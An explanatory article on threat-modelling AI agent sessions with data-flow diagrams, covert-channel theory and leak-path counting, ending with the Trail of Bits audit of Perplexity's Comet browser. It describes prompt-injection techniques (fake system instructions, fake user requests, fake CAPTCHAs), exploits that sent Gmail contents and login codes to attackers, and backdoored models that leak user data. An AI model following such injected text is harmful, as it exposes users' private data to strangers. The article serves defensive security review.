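# Data-flow diagrams in the security review of AI agent sessions, and the outbound channels they reveal

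## Agent sessions, prompt injection and data-flow diagrams

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like read a mailbox, open web pages, run code or fill in forms, and that chooses each step based on the result of the last. A security review of an agent looks, among other things, for possible exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone with no right to it. The review can start with a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, programs and data stores in a system and the data that moves between them. Software analysts devised these diagrams in the 1960s and 1970s to specify ordinary programs, and Microsoft later adapted them to security work. For an agent, the diagram covers one session and shows what enters it, what private data the agent can read, and every route by which data can leave. These routes, called outbound channels, are the hard part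 to map, because a developer may list the tool that sends email but overlook an image that the user's device loads from a stranger's server.

### The parts of a session

An agent session is one run of a model with tools, from the first input until the program discards the context, and it includes whatever the run writes to memory. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment. It illustrates them with an expense-handling agent, whose model could read a receipt without tools but could not file it. A data-flow review needs a slightly finer division.

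The model itself only turns text into more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no network connection and cannot open files. At each step it reads the context window, which is the text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the documents and tool results received so far.

An ordinary program called the harness runs around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which covers the company's software-writing agent, describes the loop as the logic that coordinates the user, the model and the tools. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness executes the call, appends the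 result to the context and sends the full context back to the model. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* points out that each request carries the full conversation, with new material at the end. The conversation grows until it exceeds the context window and the harness has to condense it.

Memory, the code sandbox and the user interface also matter because each can have connections of its own. Memory is a store that outlasts the session, so a sentence written today may appear in the context of another session next week. A code sandbox is an isolated machine, physical or virtual, in which the harness runs code that the model has written. The isolation should limit what the code can reach. Data often travels beyond the user interface, which may turn the model's text into live links and pictures and may have to request a picture from a server to show it.

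A diagram with a single box for "the assistant" would hide all of this. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### Instructions and data in one text

Prompt injection is text in an input that the model follows as an instruction, although the user did not give that instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that many people now use it to mean a user talking a model into saying what its vendor forbids, which he calls jailbreaking. The distinction matters to a reviewer because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection, where the attacker may never access the system.

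*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden line as an instruction.

SQL injection exploits the same confusion between instructions and data. An attacker types SQL code into a web form, and the database executes it. Parameterised queries fix this flaw by passing the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues that language models cannot be fixed this way, because instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train models to prioritise instructions from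 the proper source, mark off data, or scan for suspicious text. These measures can make attacks harder, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider without privileges can manipulate into using its own on the outsider's behalf.

This argument rests on how the models work, and David C concludes only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. Willison is similarly careful not to claim that any single attempt will succeed, since the same injected text may work on one run and fail on the next. The success rate matters less for a data-flow diagram, because the diagram records which flows are possible and an attacker whose first email fails can usually send more.

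The same mechanism also affects secrecy. If the model computes each token from everything before it in the context, a salary figure that entered at the third step can affect anything the model produces at the thirtieth, including the wording of a reply, a search query, a file name, or whether it calls a tool at all. Most outputs will carry no trace of the figure, but the mechanism does not guarantee this. Inspecting the output cannot confirm that the figure is absent, because injected instructions may have led the model to write it in a disguised form. Condensing the conversation does not solve the problem, because the model writes the summary with the figure still in its context.

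So the cautious assumption is that every output produced after a private item enters the context may depend on that item. This certainly overcounts the dependent outputs, but it excludes anything the model produced before the item arrived.

### The data-flow diagram

Accounts of the diagram's origin differ slightly. *Larry L. Constantine*, a biographical entry from the IEEE Computer Society, credits Constantine with introducing it in 1967, based on earlier "data flow graphs" by Martin and Estrin, and says that a 1974 article in the *IBM Systems Journal* first made it widely accessible. In *Structured Analysis*, DeMarco (2002) recalls working on telephone switch software at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the mid-1960s, using long narrative specifications that he and his colleagues found nearly impossible to use. A simulation group under Erna Hoover had drawn the same system as a network of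 components with information flowing between them, and the programmers worked from that instead. One of them remarked that "the diagram was a better spec than the spec." In 1975 DeMarco turned the idea into a two-day seminar for Ed Yourdon's training company, under the fashionable name of structured analysis, and by the end of that year a dozen instructors were teaching it.

Looking back in 2001, DeMarco thought that data-flow diagrams suited control systems far better than business systems built around a database, where the structure of the stored data tells an analyst more. He had come to regard data flow as one essential view of a system among several. This objection has less force in a security review, where the question is where data goes, but it still applies. A mailbox appears on the diagram as one store, so a reader can't see that it holds both a stranger's message and the user's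 password-reset emails unless someone writes that in.

The diagram has four kinds of element. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, gives their definitions and symbols:

- An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is anything outside the designers' control, such as a person, a web site or another company's system.
- A process, drawn as a circle, is running code. In an agent session the model, the harness, the sandbox and the user interface are all processes.
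- A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, is data at rest: a file, a database, the agent's memory.
- A data flow, drawn as an arrow, is information moving between the other elements.

Adam Shostack, who was then in charge of this method at Microsoft, says the company chose data-flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and because many attacks on software involve data moving through the system. A typical diagram there had between 10 and 150 elements.

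Microsoft added the trust boundary, drawn as a dotted line or box, to data-flow diagrams for security work. Shostack defines it as a place where the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. Microsoft's *Threat modeling once again* widens the definition to include any place where one component does not trust another, even if both run with equal privilege. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that trust boundaries are perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

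Agents are somewhat difficult to represent in data-flow diagrams. Microsoft defines a data flow as the movement of data, not code, but an email that enters the context window as data may act as a command once it is there. A reviewer can draw a boundary between the outside world and the context window, but there is no boundary inside the window, where the developer's instructions, a stranger's email and a private file are all part of one text. The boundary at the window's entrance is therefore the last point where the system's components can still separate these by source.

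Once the diagram is drawn, the reviewer needs a way to turn it into a list of things that could go wrong. Microsoft's method is STRIDE, a mnemonic for six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) proposed it to the company's product teams in *The threats to our products*, which appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack in *20 Years of STRIDE*, did not become public for more than a decade. Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each threat with the security property it violates, and the examples below follow that chart.

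| Threat | Property it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Altering a packet as it crosses the local network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have sent an email that one did send |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Publishing a list of customers on a web site |
| Denial of service | Availability | Sending packets that use up a machine's processing time |
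| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A remote internet user running commands on the machine |

The reviewer checks each element of the diagram. According to Hernan and colleagues, processes are open to all six threats, external entities to spoofing and repudiation, and data flows and stores to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Microsoft had earlier asked its teams to brainstorm and found that a structured method worked better. Shostack claims only that the method is useful, not that it is the right one.

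A leak from an agent session counts as information disclosure, but it rarely involves only one element of the diagram. Typically, an outsider who is only allowed to send mail gains the use of the session's privileges, which is roughly elevation of privilege, and the disclosure then happens elsewhere in the diagram. Hernan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They cannot show that components that are safe separately stay safe when combined, and threats often appear only in the combination. An agent review also needs a question about how elements combine.

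### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can get such an agent to send out the private data.

A reviewer can find a leak path by tracing three kinds of arrows on the diagram. The first leads into the context window from an untrusted source, meaning an input whose content an attacker could write. The second leads into the context window from a private store. The third leads from the model's output to someone outside, either directly or through other processes. If all three are present in one session, or across sessions that share a memory, the reviewer has found a leak path.

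A single tool can be enough to leak private data. Willison's example is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets users connect tools to agents. An agent using that server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read the user's private code repositories, and create pull requests that carried the private material out. Email alone comes close to this, since a mailbox holds private data and any stranger can add text to it.

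Willison lists fourteen cases of this in real products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. He collected these reports rather than drawing a sample, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they show the same pattern recurring across vendors who had strong reasons to avoid it. He notes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel.

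That kind of repair depends on someone first finding the outbound channel. It also does little for users who combine tools from different vendors, because no single vendor can see the whole diagram.

Of the three conditions, the ability to communicate is the hardest to check. A reviewer can usually list the private stores, because somebody had to grant access to them, and can treat any content from outside as untrusted. But Willison calls the possible ways out "almost limitless" and mentions API requests, image loads and links that the user only has to click. Removing any one of the conditions defeats this attack, though a session can still leak data by accident, for instance when nobody has told the model to keep client names out of web searches and it includes one.

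### Lampson's confinement problem

Listing all the ways data can leave a system was difficult long before language models. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs a program, the service, that somebody else owns, and who must give it confidential data to work on. Lampson assumes that the system already prevents the service from reading anything else. The confinement problem is to stop the service from sending its owner the data it legitimately received. He observes that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

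Lampson then lists ways a service could leak data to its owner. If it has memory, it can keep the data until the owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file where the owner will find it, or send the owner a message. It can also encode information in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. Restricting the bill's format may limit this last leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson says eliminating it requires more far-reaching measures.

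A leak through file locks is more surprising. If the system refuses to open a file that another program already has open, the service can send one bit by either opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. With two more files to keep the programs in step, the service can send a stream of bits without writing anything. Finally, the service can vary how heavily it uses the machine while another program measures the changes in performance. This signal is noisy, but with suitable encoding it can carry a message reliably, though perhaps slowly, as long as the service has some effect on the machine's performance.

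Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. Storage covers anything the service can write and an unconfined program can read, including the file locks. A legitimate channel, such as the bill, exists to carry information but can carry more than intended. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are those "not intended for information transfer at all."

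Lampson's scheme fits an agent session with one adjustment. Unlike Lampson's adversary, who owns the program, an attacker who plants text in a web page owns nothing in the session. Prompt injection still gives that attacker some of an owner's control over what the program does, so a cautious reviewer treats the model as Lampson treated the service. The agent's memory and shared files are then storage channels. Its replies, search queries and emails are legitimate channels, and the timing of its requests could serve as a covert channel.

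A hidden outbound channel is one missing from the diagram, the documentation or the designers' assumptions, which is different from a covert channel in Lampson's sense. For example, loading images in a chat window is an intended feature, but it can be a hidden channel if nobody considered that it could send data out.

Lampson considers it impractical to confine a program by forbidding it to call any other program. He instead requires that whatever a confined program calls be either trusted or confined too. In an agent session, this rule extends the review to every tool and to whatever the tools call in turn. For the legitimate and covert channels, he proposes that the customer, not the service, determine what goes into them or, as a less demanding option, that the system limit how much they can carry. These measures require a complete list of channels. Lampson thought their number "surprisingly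 large, but certainly not infinite", and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

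## How to draw the diagram for one session

Lampson's doubt still applies, so no procedure can guarantee a complete list of channels, but working in a fixed order makes it harder to forget one. A reviewer can draw the diagram for one agent session in seven steps:

1. Fix the scope of the session.
2. List the inputs and who can write each of them.
3. List what the session's credentials can read, including anything the task does not need.
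4. List the outbound channels.
5. Draw the trust boundaries.
6. Enumerate the leak paths.
7. Test, from inside the session, every arrow that the diagram marks as blocked.

In this invented example, a buyer at a manufacturing company asks an assistant each morning to summarise emails from suppliers and update a shared sheet of delivery dates. Colleagues can edit the sheet and suppliers can view it. The emails often link to a supplier's web page or come with a PDF price list.

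### Scope, inputs and private stores

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* begins by documenting what the system does, who interacts with it and what data it processes and stores. For an agent session, the reviewer also needs to note whose account the session uses, which tools it has and where the user reads the reply. The reviewer should take the list of tools from the running configuration, because design documents go out of date. Microsoft describes how people building agents in its Copilot Studio may copy a sample web request or test an internal address and unintentionally leave the agent able to make such calls.

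The supplier session starts with the buyer's request and ends when the harness discards the context, but the diagram also covers the notes the session saves to memory. In the attacks that *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests, an email assistant copies text from a stranger's message into memory, where it can influence many later sessions. The diagram therefore needs one arrow from the session to memory and another from memory back to the session.

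Next, the reviewer asks who could write each input, which may be a larger group than the people who normally do. The buyer's request and the developer's instructions have known authors, but anyone who knows the buyer's address can send an email. The owner of a web page can change it at any time, and several people may have handled a PDF before the supplier attached it. The emails, web page and PDF in the example are therefore untrusted sources. Memory is not yet one, assuming it holds only what the buyer has typed, but it becomes one as soon as the assistant saves something from a supplier's email.

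To identify the private stores, the reviewer checks what the assistant's credentials can open rather than what its task requires, because injected instructions may direct it outside the task. The assistant needs only the morning's supplier emails and one sheet, but its credentials may open the whole mailbox, including password resets and letters about pay, and every file on the shared drive that the buyer can open. The other two private stores are memory and the credentials themselves, which the harness may keep in a file that one of the assistant's tools can read. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loads credentials from a settings file while debugging a program and later puts them in an outgoing email.

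Other reviewers might list more stores. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) also counts three other things as sensitive: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the internal configuration and the context that agents pass to one another. These belong on the diagram if letting an outsider read them would do harm. The example includes only four stores: mailbox, shared drive, memory and credentials.

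### Finding the outbound channels

The reviewer can start the list of outbound channels with the assistant's tools, which can send mail, fetch a web address, run a search, edit the sheet and start a sub-agent (a second model run that takes on part of the work). Data can also leave through side effects that no tool description mentions. To find these, the reviewer can go through everything the session does and ask who can observe each effect.

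*Privacy protocols* (2019) gives the theory behind this question. If Alice sees a difference that only Bob's or Carol's inputs could have caused, she has learned one bit about what they did, even if she doesn't know what they entered or which of them entered it. Noninterference rules this out by requiring that if two sets of inputs look the same to Alice, the outputs must look the same to her too.

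To find the supplier assistant's outbound channels, the reviewer can imagine two runs that differ only in one private fact, such as whether the mailbox contains a rival supplier's offer. If anyone outside could tell the two runs apart, an outbound channel reaches them. This test gives nine channels for the supplier assistant.

| Outbound channel | Who can observe it |
|---|---|
| Sent mail | The recipients and their mail providers |
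| URL fetch | The operator of the web server, who sees the full address |
| Search query | The search company |
| Displayed reply | The buyer, and any server that supplies a picture in the reply |
| DNS, the lookup that turns a site's name into a network address | The operator of the name server for that site |
| Log | Staff and contractors who can open it |
| Notification preview | Anyone who can see the buyer's phone, and the service that delivers the notification |
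| Sub-agent | Anyone who can observe what the sub-agent does |
| Shared sheet | Colleagues and suppliers |

An observer may learn something even when the content is harmless. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs agents, lists four signals that remain after its other restrictions: the time between calls, the length of an output, whether the agent makes a call at all, and its choice among several acceptable phrasings. For example, if the assistant may fetch only one fixed web address, the address carries no private data, but the site's owner still sees whether and when the request arrives. According to *AgenticOS*, designers cannot eliminate these signals completely, so its design aims to make them slow and easy to monitor.

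The observer question covers leaks that need help from inside as well as those that don't. *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) uses "covert flow" only when two parties cooperate to pass information, and "interference" when an observer works something out alone. In an agent session, prompt injection can make the agent cooperate. But a supplier could also notice, without attacking anything, that a delivery date on the sheet always moves shortly after a competitor announces a delay.

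### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

A reviewer who relies on imagination to list effects will miss some. Richard Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) describes a more systematic method, written for operating systems in which several programs share one machine. The matrix has a row for each attribute of a shared resource, such as a file's contents or whether the file is locked, and a column for each operation. The analyst puts an R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute or depends on it, and an M if the operation can modify it.

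Splitting resources into attributes reveals unexpected channels, because two programs may have access to different aspects of the same file. In Kemmerer's example, a program can lock a file for writing only if nobody has it open for reading. A program with only write permission can therefore receive a signal from one with read permission by trying the lock. Lampson had described a similar file-lock leak ten years earlier, but Kemmerer's method finds this one by checking a table cell by cell.

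Here is a small part of the matrix for the supplier assistant. The last two columns are things that outsiders do.

| Resource | Session reads mail | Session fetches a URL | Session updates sheet | Supplier opens sheet | Site owner reads server log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | R | (R) | (R) | (R) | (R) |
| Context window | R, M | R, M | R, M | (R) | (R) |
| Sheet: cell contents | | | M | R | |
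| Sheet: time of last edit | | | M | R | |
| Web server's log | | M | | | R |

All three session operations have R and M in the context row, because the model chooses each call from the context and the harness then adds the result to it. The Rs in brackets are indirect. To find them using Kemmerer's method, the analyst takes each R and looks along its row for an M. If there is one, the operation with the M may have based its change on other resources, so the analyst copies that operation's Rs into the column of the original R. The analyst repeats this until no new Rs appear.

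In the example, a supplier who opens the sheet reads cells that the session modified. The session based its edit on the context window, so the supplier's column gets an R in the context window row. Reading mail had modified the context window, so the supplier's column also gets an R in the mailbox row. The supplier still can't open the mailbox, but the cells they read may depend on its contents.

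Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and the two must have some way to start the exchange and keep its steps in order. The matrix shows whether the first three conditions hold, but the analyst has to think of a scenario that satisfies the fourth. With an agent, an attacker can satisfy it by injecting instructions for when the model should act and how it should encode the data.

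The sheet's time of last edit passes the first three tests, although a designer would probably not think of it as an output. A reviewer who had written only "shared sheet" might have restricted the cells' contents but not the edit time.

An agent review has to change one of Kemmerer's rules and keep a candidate channel on the list even if the two programs can already communicate legally. Kemmerer dismisses such channels because he is looking for ways round the access rules. He would dismiss the cell contents, since the assistant has permission to write to the sheet and the suppliers have permission to read it. But a legal channel can carry a private email as easily as a delivery date.

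After finding a channel, Kemmerer estimates how many bits per second it could carry, then decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. He reports that the method revealed channels in a secure network system with a worst case of 5,000 bits per second and a typical rate of 20, although noise made the real rates much lower. Even at 20 bits per second, a 20-character password, at 8 bits per character, would take only 8 seconds to send. An assistant that edits a sheet once each morning could send very little through the timing of its edits, so a reviewer could reasonably put that channel near the bottom of the list.

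The matrix is weaker at finding timing channels than storage channels. The University of Texas at Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* presents it as a method for storage channels only. Kemmerer includes a timing example by adding a row for the system clock, but the analyst has to devise the signalling scheme. He also says that the method increases confidence but doesn't guarantee that the analyst has found every channel, and that a matrix built from a written description will miss some channels that appear only in the code. For instance, one program can signal another by filling a table that has limited space, which causes an error that the other program detects. A request quota shared by several agents could leak information in the same way, and few design documents would mention it.

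### Trust boundaries and leak paths

The reviewer adds the trust boundaries after drawing the elements and arrows. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* uses lines for large changes of trust, such as the internet, and boxes for smaller ones. In the example, a line separates the company from the internet, and boxes surround the buyer's phone and the context window. *Silent Egress* (2026) likewise places the trust boundary at the component that assembles the context, and Microsoft calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary" in AI systems.

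The reviewer has to follow each arrow to its end, as the shared sheet shows. The sheet belongs to the company, so the arrow from the session to the sheet seems to stay inside the outer line, but the next arrow, from the sheet to the suppliers, crosses it. The reviewer also has to follow the arrows that leave logs and sub-agents, because each can pass data on to someone else.

A candidate leak path combines one untrusted source, one private store and one outbound channel. In one such path, a PDF tells the model to look through the shared drive and put what it finds in a search query. The example has

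3 sources × 4 stores × 9 channels = 108 candidate leak paths.

A session with three untrusted sources, four private stores and nine outbound channels has 3 × 4 × 9 = 108 combinations of source, store and channel. Closing one channel eliminates 3 × 4 = 12 of them, removing one private store eliminates 27, and removing one untrusted source eliminates 36. A session with no private store has none. Once memory contains text from a supplier's email, it counts as a fourth untrusted source, and the total rises to 144.

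An attacker needs only one path, so the total does not measure risk. If the company closes eight of the nine channels, the 12 remaining paths may be enough to leak everything. A path is open only if its three arrows are open, so the reviewer can find out which of the 108 paths are open by checking only 3 + 4 + 9 = 16 arrows, provided that no arrow's status depends on another's.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, states the conditions for a leak more fully, as the conjunction

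S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R,

where ∧ means "and". The agent must have access to a secret (S), something must trigger the malicious behaviour (T), and the agent must have authority to propose or carry out the action (A). There must also be an allowed way out, or egress path (E), and an adversary who can receive or decode what comes out (R). If any one of these conditions fails, the leak fails.

The 108 combinations cover S, E and the most common form of T, an instruction from an untrusted source. The reviewer can use the other two conditions to rule out some candidates. Microsoft warns about agents that choose both the recipient and the content of an email at run time, because an attacker could make them send internal data to an outside address. If the harness always sends the assistant's mail to the buyer, the attacker does not receive it and R fails for that channel, unless the buyer's mail is forwarded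 elsewhere.

Matsuoka's T is broader than the diagram's untrusted source. His main concern is a dormant rule, hidden in a model or its memory, that a later event activates. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies one version of this, a model with a planted backdoor. When triggered, the model looks up stored details about the user and sends them out in requests that resemble ordinary information retrieval. The trigger could be a phrase that the user types innocently. A backdoored model could therefore leak data even in a session with no untrusted source, where the count above finds no leak paths. Removing the private stores protects against both the backdoor and attacks through an untrusted source.

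### Testing the blocked arrows from inside

By this stage the reviewer will have marked some arrows as blocked, which may mean that a firewall rule or a missing permission stops the data, or only that the developer's instructions ask the model not to send it. Matsuoka argues that reducing an agent's capabilities reliably limits its reach only if something independent of the model enforces every limit. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets does not meet that condition, so an arrow blocked only by such a list should appear as open in the diagram.

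To test the remaining blocks, the reviewer places a made-up secret in each private store and tries to send it out from the point where the block should stop it. If the assistant can run code in a sandbox, a short test program inside it can try to contact a server that the reviewer controls. The program should try both a web request and a DNS lookup, since a firewall may stop one and let the other through. An ordinary scan from the internet would miss an open outbound channel because it checks what can get in.

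Where possible, the test should bypass the model. The reviewer can call the mail tool directly with an outside test address, or have the user interface display a reply containing an image from a test server. If the reviewer instead asks the model to send the email and it refuses, it might still comply on the next attempt. The reviewer should also check the test server's log and the test mailbox, because a tool can report an error after its request has left.

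The reviewer can also test for noninterference by running the session twice, changing only the secret, and comparing what each observer receives. Models often give different outputs for the same input, so a single pair of runs proves little. A consistent difference over many runs reveals a channel, but finding none does not rule a channel out, because the runs may not have included the instruction that would make the model use it.

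### The objection that everything connects

A sceptic could say that all this work produces very little, because the diagram can't separate a dangerous flow from a harmless one. Inputs of every trust level share one context, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so any input can influence any output. The 108 paths are every possible combination, and the completed matrix has an R in the mailbox row for both outsiders.

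Drawing finer arrows inside a single context window would be pointless. The diagram is useful because it shows which sources, stores and channels connect to that window. These vary between sessions, even within one product, and designers can change them. If the buyer opens a PDF in a session without access to the mailbox, drive, memory or credentials, that session has no leak paths, whatever the assistant can do in other sessions. Similarly, Matsuoka's comparison of deployments places the highest system-level risk where one invocation of a self-hosted agent has both access to secrets and uncontrolled authority or egress.

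Suppose the harness splits the work between two sessions. The first reads one email, with its PDF and linked web page, and has no access to the four private stores. It can return only an order number and a date. An ordinary program checks that the order exists and the date is valid, then updates the sheet. The second session, which can access the private stores, writes the buyer's summary from the checked records.

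The reading session has 3 × 0 × 9 = 0 leak paths. The second session has private stores but no untrusted source, because a hostile supplier can submit a false date but cannot fit an instruction into the date field. As a result, the buyer gets a much less detailed summary. If the designers add a free-text field for comments, the second session gains an untrusted source, and there are 1 × 4 × 9 = 36 leak paths across the two linked sessions.

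The zero for the reading session also depends on the attacker already knowing what is in the email. The supplier who wrote it does, but someone else who controls the linked web page may not, and could tell the model to send the email's text to another server. In that case the email is itself a private store, and the web page needs its own session.

Labels can distinguish flows within a session. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes labelling sensitive data when a tool reads it and blocking any tool call that would carry labelled data to an unauthorised destination. At the least, this records the order of events. A web request that the assistant makes before it opens the mailbox carries no mailbox data, so the harness can allow it. Once the mailbox text enters the context, though, a cautious harness has to label every later output.

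In one test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a research agent reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and puts a reworded confidential patient note into its report. FIDES, an earlier system that labels sources and destinations, flags the path from web page to report, but the same rule would flag an ordinary research report that contained nothing sensitive. In another case, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast to memory and uses it in a report three days later. FIDES misses this flow because its labels are lost when the first session ends, unless the system stores them with the data.

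Their own system, NeuroTaint, stores the labels with the memory and looks for similar meaning even where the words have changed. It also asks whether the agent would still have made a particular tool call if neutral text had replaced the suspect source. On the team's benchmark of 400 scenarios, it achieved an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. (F1 combines the rate of false alarms with the rate of missed cases, and 1 is perfect.)

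This is a large difference, but Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect. NeuroTaint also works from logs after the session and does not cover text that an attacker has disguised, for instance with lookalike characters. A reviewer can use it to help decide which of the 108 paths to examine first, but not to justify deleting one from the diagram.

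### Microsoft's reference data flows

Microsoft's guidance on data flows for agents, *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations*, starts with the user's prompt, which enters the system as raw data. An orchestrator, either a language model or ordinary code, matches the prompt to a suitable response, sometimes over several rounds. The article's example, "summarize my emails", is close to the supplier assistant's task and requires tool calls that connect the user's identity to the right email accounts. Microsoft treats each step as a potential security boundary where designers must enforce trust, traceability and transparency.

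Following a request forward like this works well for the third step of the procedure, because it shows where the user's identity is used to gain access to a mailbox. The article's text advises designers to account for a list of components, namely client interfaces, orchestration services, models, tool integrations and data sources. It does not cover who can write the emails or who can observe the summary. To answer the observer question, a reviewer starts at the other end of the data flow, with the people who might receive the data.

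A reviewer can see the difference by comparing the nine channels with the longer list in Microsoft's *Agent architecture components*. The displayed reply belongs to the client, and the orchestrator or the tools would start a sub-agent. Sent mail, URL fetches, search queries and sheet edits come under tool calling and the interfaces it uses. A log would probably come under the storage infrastructure. DNS has no obvious place, because a lookup is a side effect of another component's request. The notification preview also fits poorly, since the phone's operating system may display it outside the client. A component list is a good way to check that the diagram has no missing processes, but a reviewer who used only the list could easily miss DNS lookups and notification previews.

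Microsoft also describes a more restricted flow for what it calls declarative agents. Microsoft runs the orchestration, while developers supply instructions, data sources and plugins. The diagram marks the parts developers control in blue. Marking control this way would be useful in any agent diagram, because it shows who can close a channel.

Declarative agents retrieve data and call external tools in sequence, and developers cannot chain operations on the retrieved data or run them in a loop. If the supplier assistant worked this way, it could not read the mailbox and then choose a web address to fetch based on what it found. The orchestration enforces this restriction, so it would hold even if an injected instruction caused the model to attempt this. The displayed reply could still contain anything the session had retrieved.

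## Review of an AI browser before launch: Perplexity Comet

Microsoft's declarative agents work with data sources that a developer has chosen, but the assistant in an AI browser can open any site where the user is logged in. Perplexity, an AI search company, built such an assistant into the sidebar of its browser, Comet, and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test it before launch. Trail of Bits ran the tests in April 2025 and described them in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

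### From two trust zones to five exploits

The reviewers first divided the browser into two main trust zones. The user's machine held the browser profiles, browsing data and cookies (small files that keep a user logged in to a site). Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at which of the assistant's tools moved data between the zones, such as those for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history.

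These tools can form a complete path for leaking private data. A stranger's page enters the context when the user asks for a summary, private mail enters when the assistant opens Gmail with the user's cookies, and both can influence the next web request. As in Willison's GitHub example, a single tool can provide the whole path if it loads pages as the logged-in user.

The testers then wrote pages designed to make the assistant follow this path. They identified four injection techniques:

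- Summarisation instructions, which the assistant often followed because the user had asked for a summary.
- Fake security mechanisms, such as a false CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs).
- Fake system instructions, formatted to look as if they came from the assistant's developer.
- Fake user requests, formatted to look as if the user had typed them.

Trail of Bits describes five exploits built from these techniques, some of which combined two. All five started with a request to summarise the attacker's page and ended with Gmail content on the attacker's server. In one, the attacker wrote on the page that its text was spread over several addresses, the first of which redirected the browser to Gmail. The assistant collected the pieces, including the mail, and sent them in another request to the attacker's site. Checking the address first requested would have revealed only the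 attacker's site, so a reviewer has to follow each request through any redirects to the server that answers it.

Another exploit used a fake system warning that worked only because of three accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. A reviewer who had tried only the corrected version might have marked the path as blocked.

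Trail of Bits says its threat model helped it develop the attacks systematically. But nobody ran a second review without a diagram, so the case can't show how many of the attacks came from the diagram. All five exploits follow the same path, from a web page through Gmail to a web server, and an experienced tester would probably have tried an ordinary web request even without the diagram. The case does show that a team can turn a simple diagram into working attacks before a product launches.

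### Perplexity's changes

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the Trail of Bits account that the firm's approach helped "identify and close these gaps before launch." Outsiders could not easily check this at the time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no published third-party testing of Comet, and Trail of Bits published its account about ten months after the tests.

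A similar leak was possible after launch. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, describes an attack on Comet. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page that had an instruction hidden in a comment. The assistant looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a login code, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

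Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be fixed on August 13, but after publishing on August 20, Brave found that Perplexity had not fully mitigated this kind of attack. Chaikin and Sahib found the flaw while comparing Comet with their company's plans. They mention no diagram, which suggests that a tester can find such a path without one.

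Trail of Bits refers readers to a blog post and a research paper from Perplexity for details of the repairs. Perplexity's published defence, BrowseSafe, mainly concerns the arrow into the context window. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, BrowseSafe treats everything from web tools as untrusted and checks it with a fast classifier, using a larger model when the classifier is uncertain. Perplexity also restricts tool permissions and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats*.

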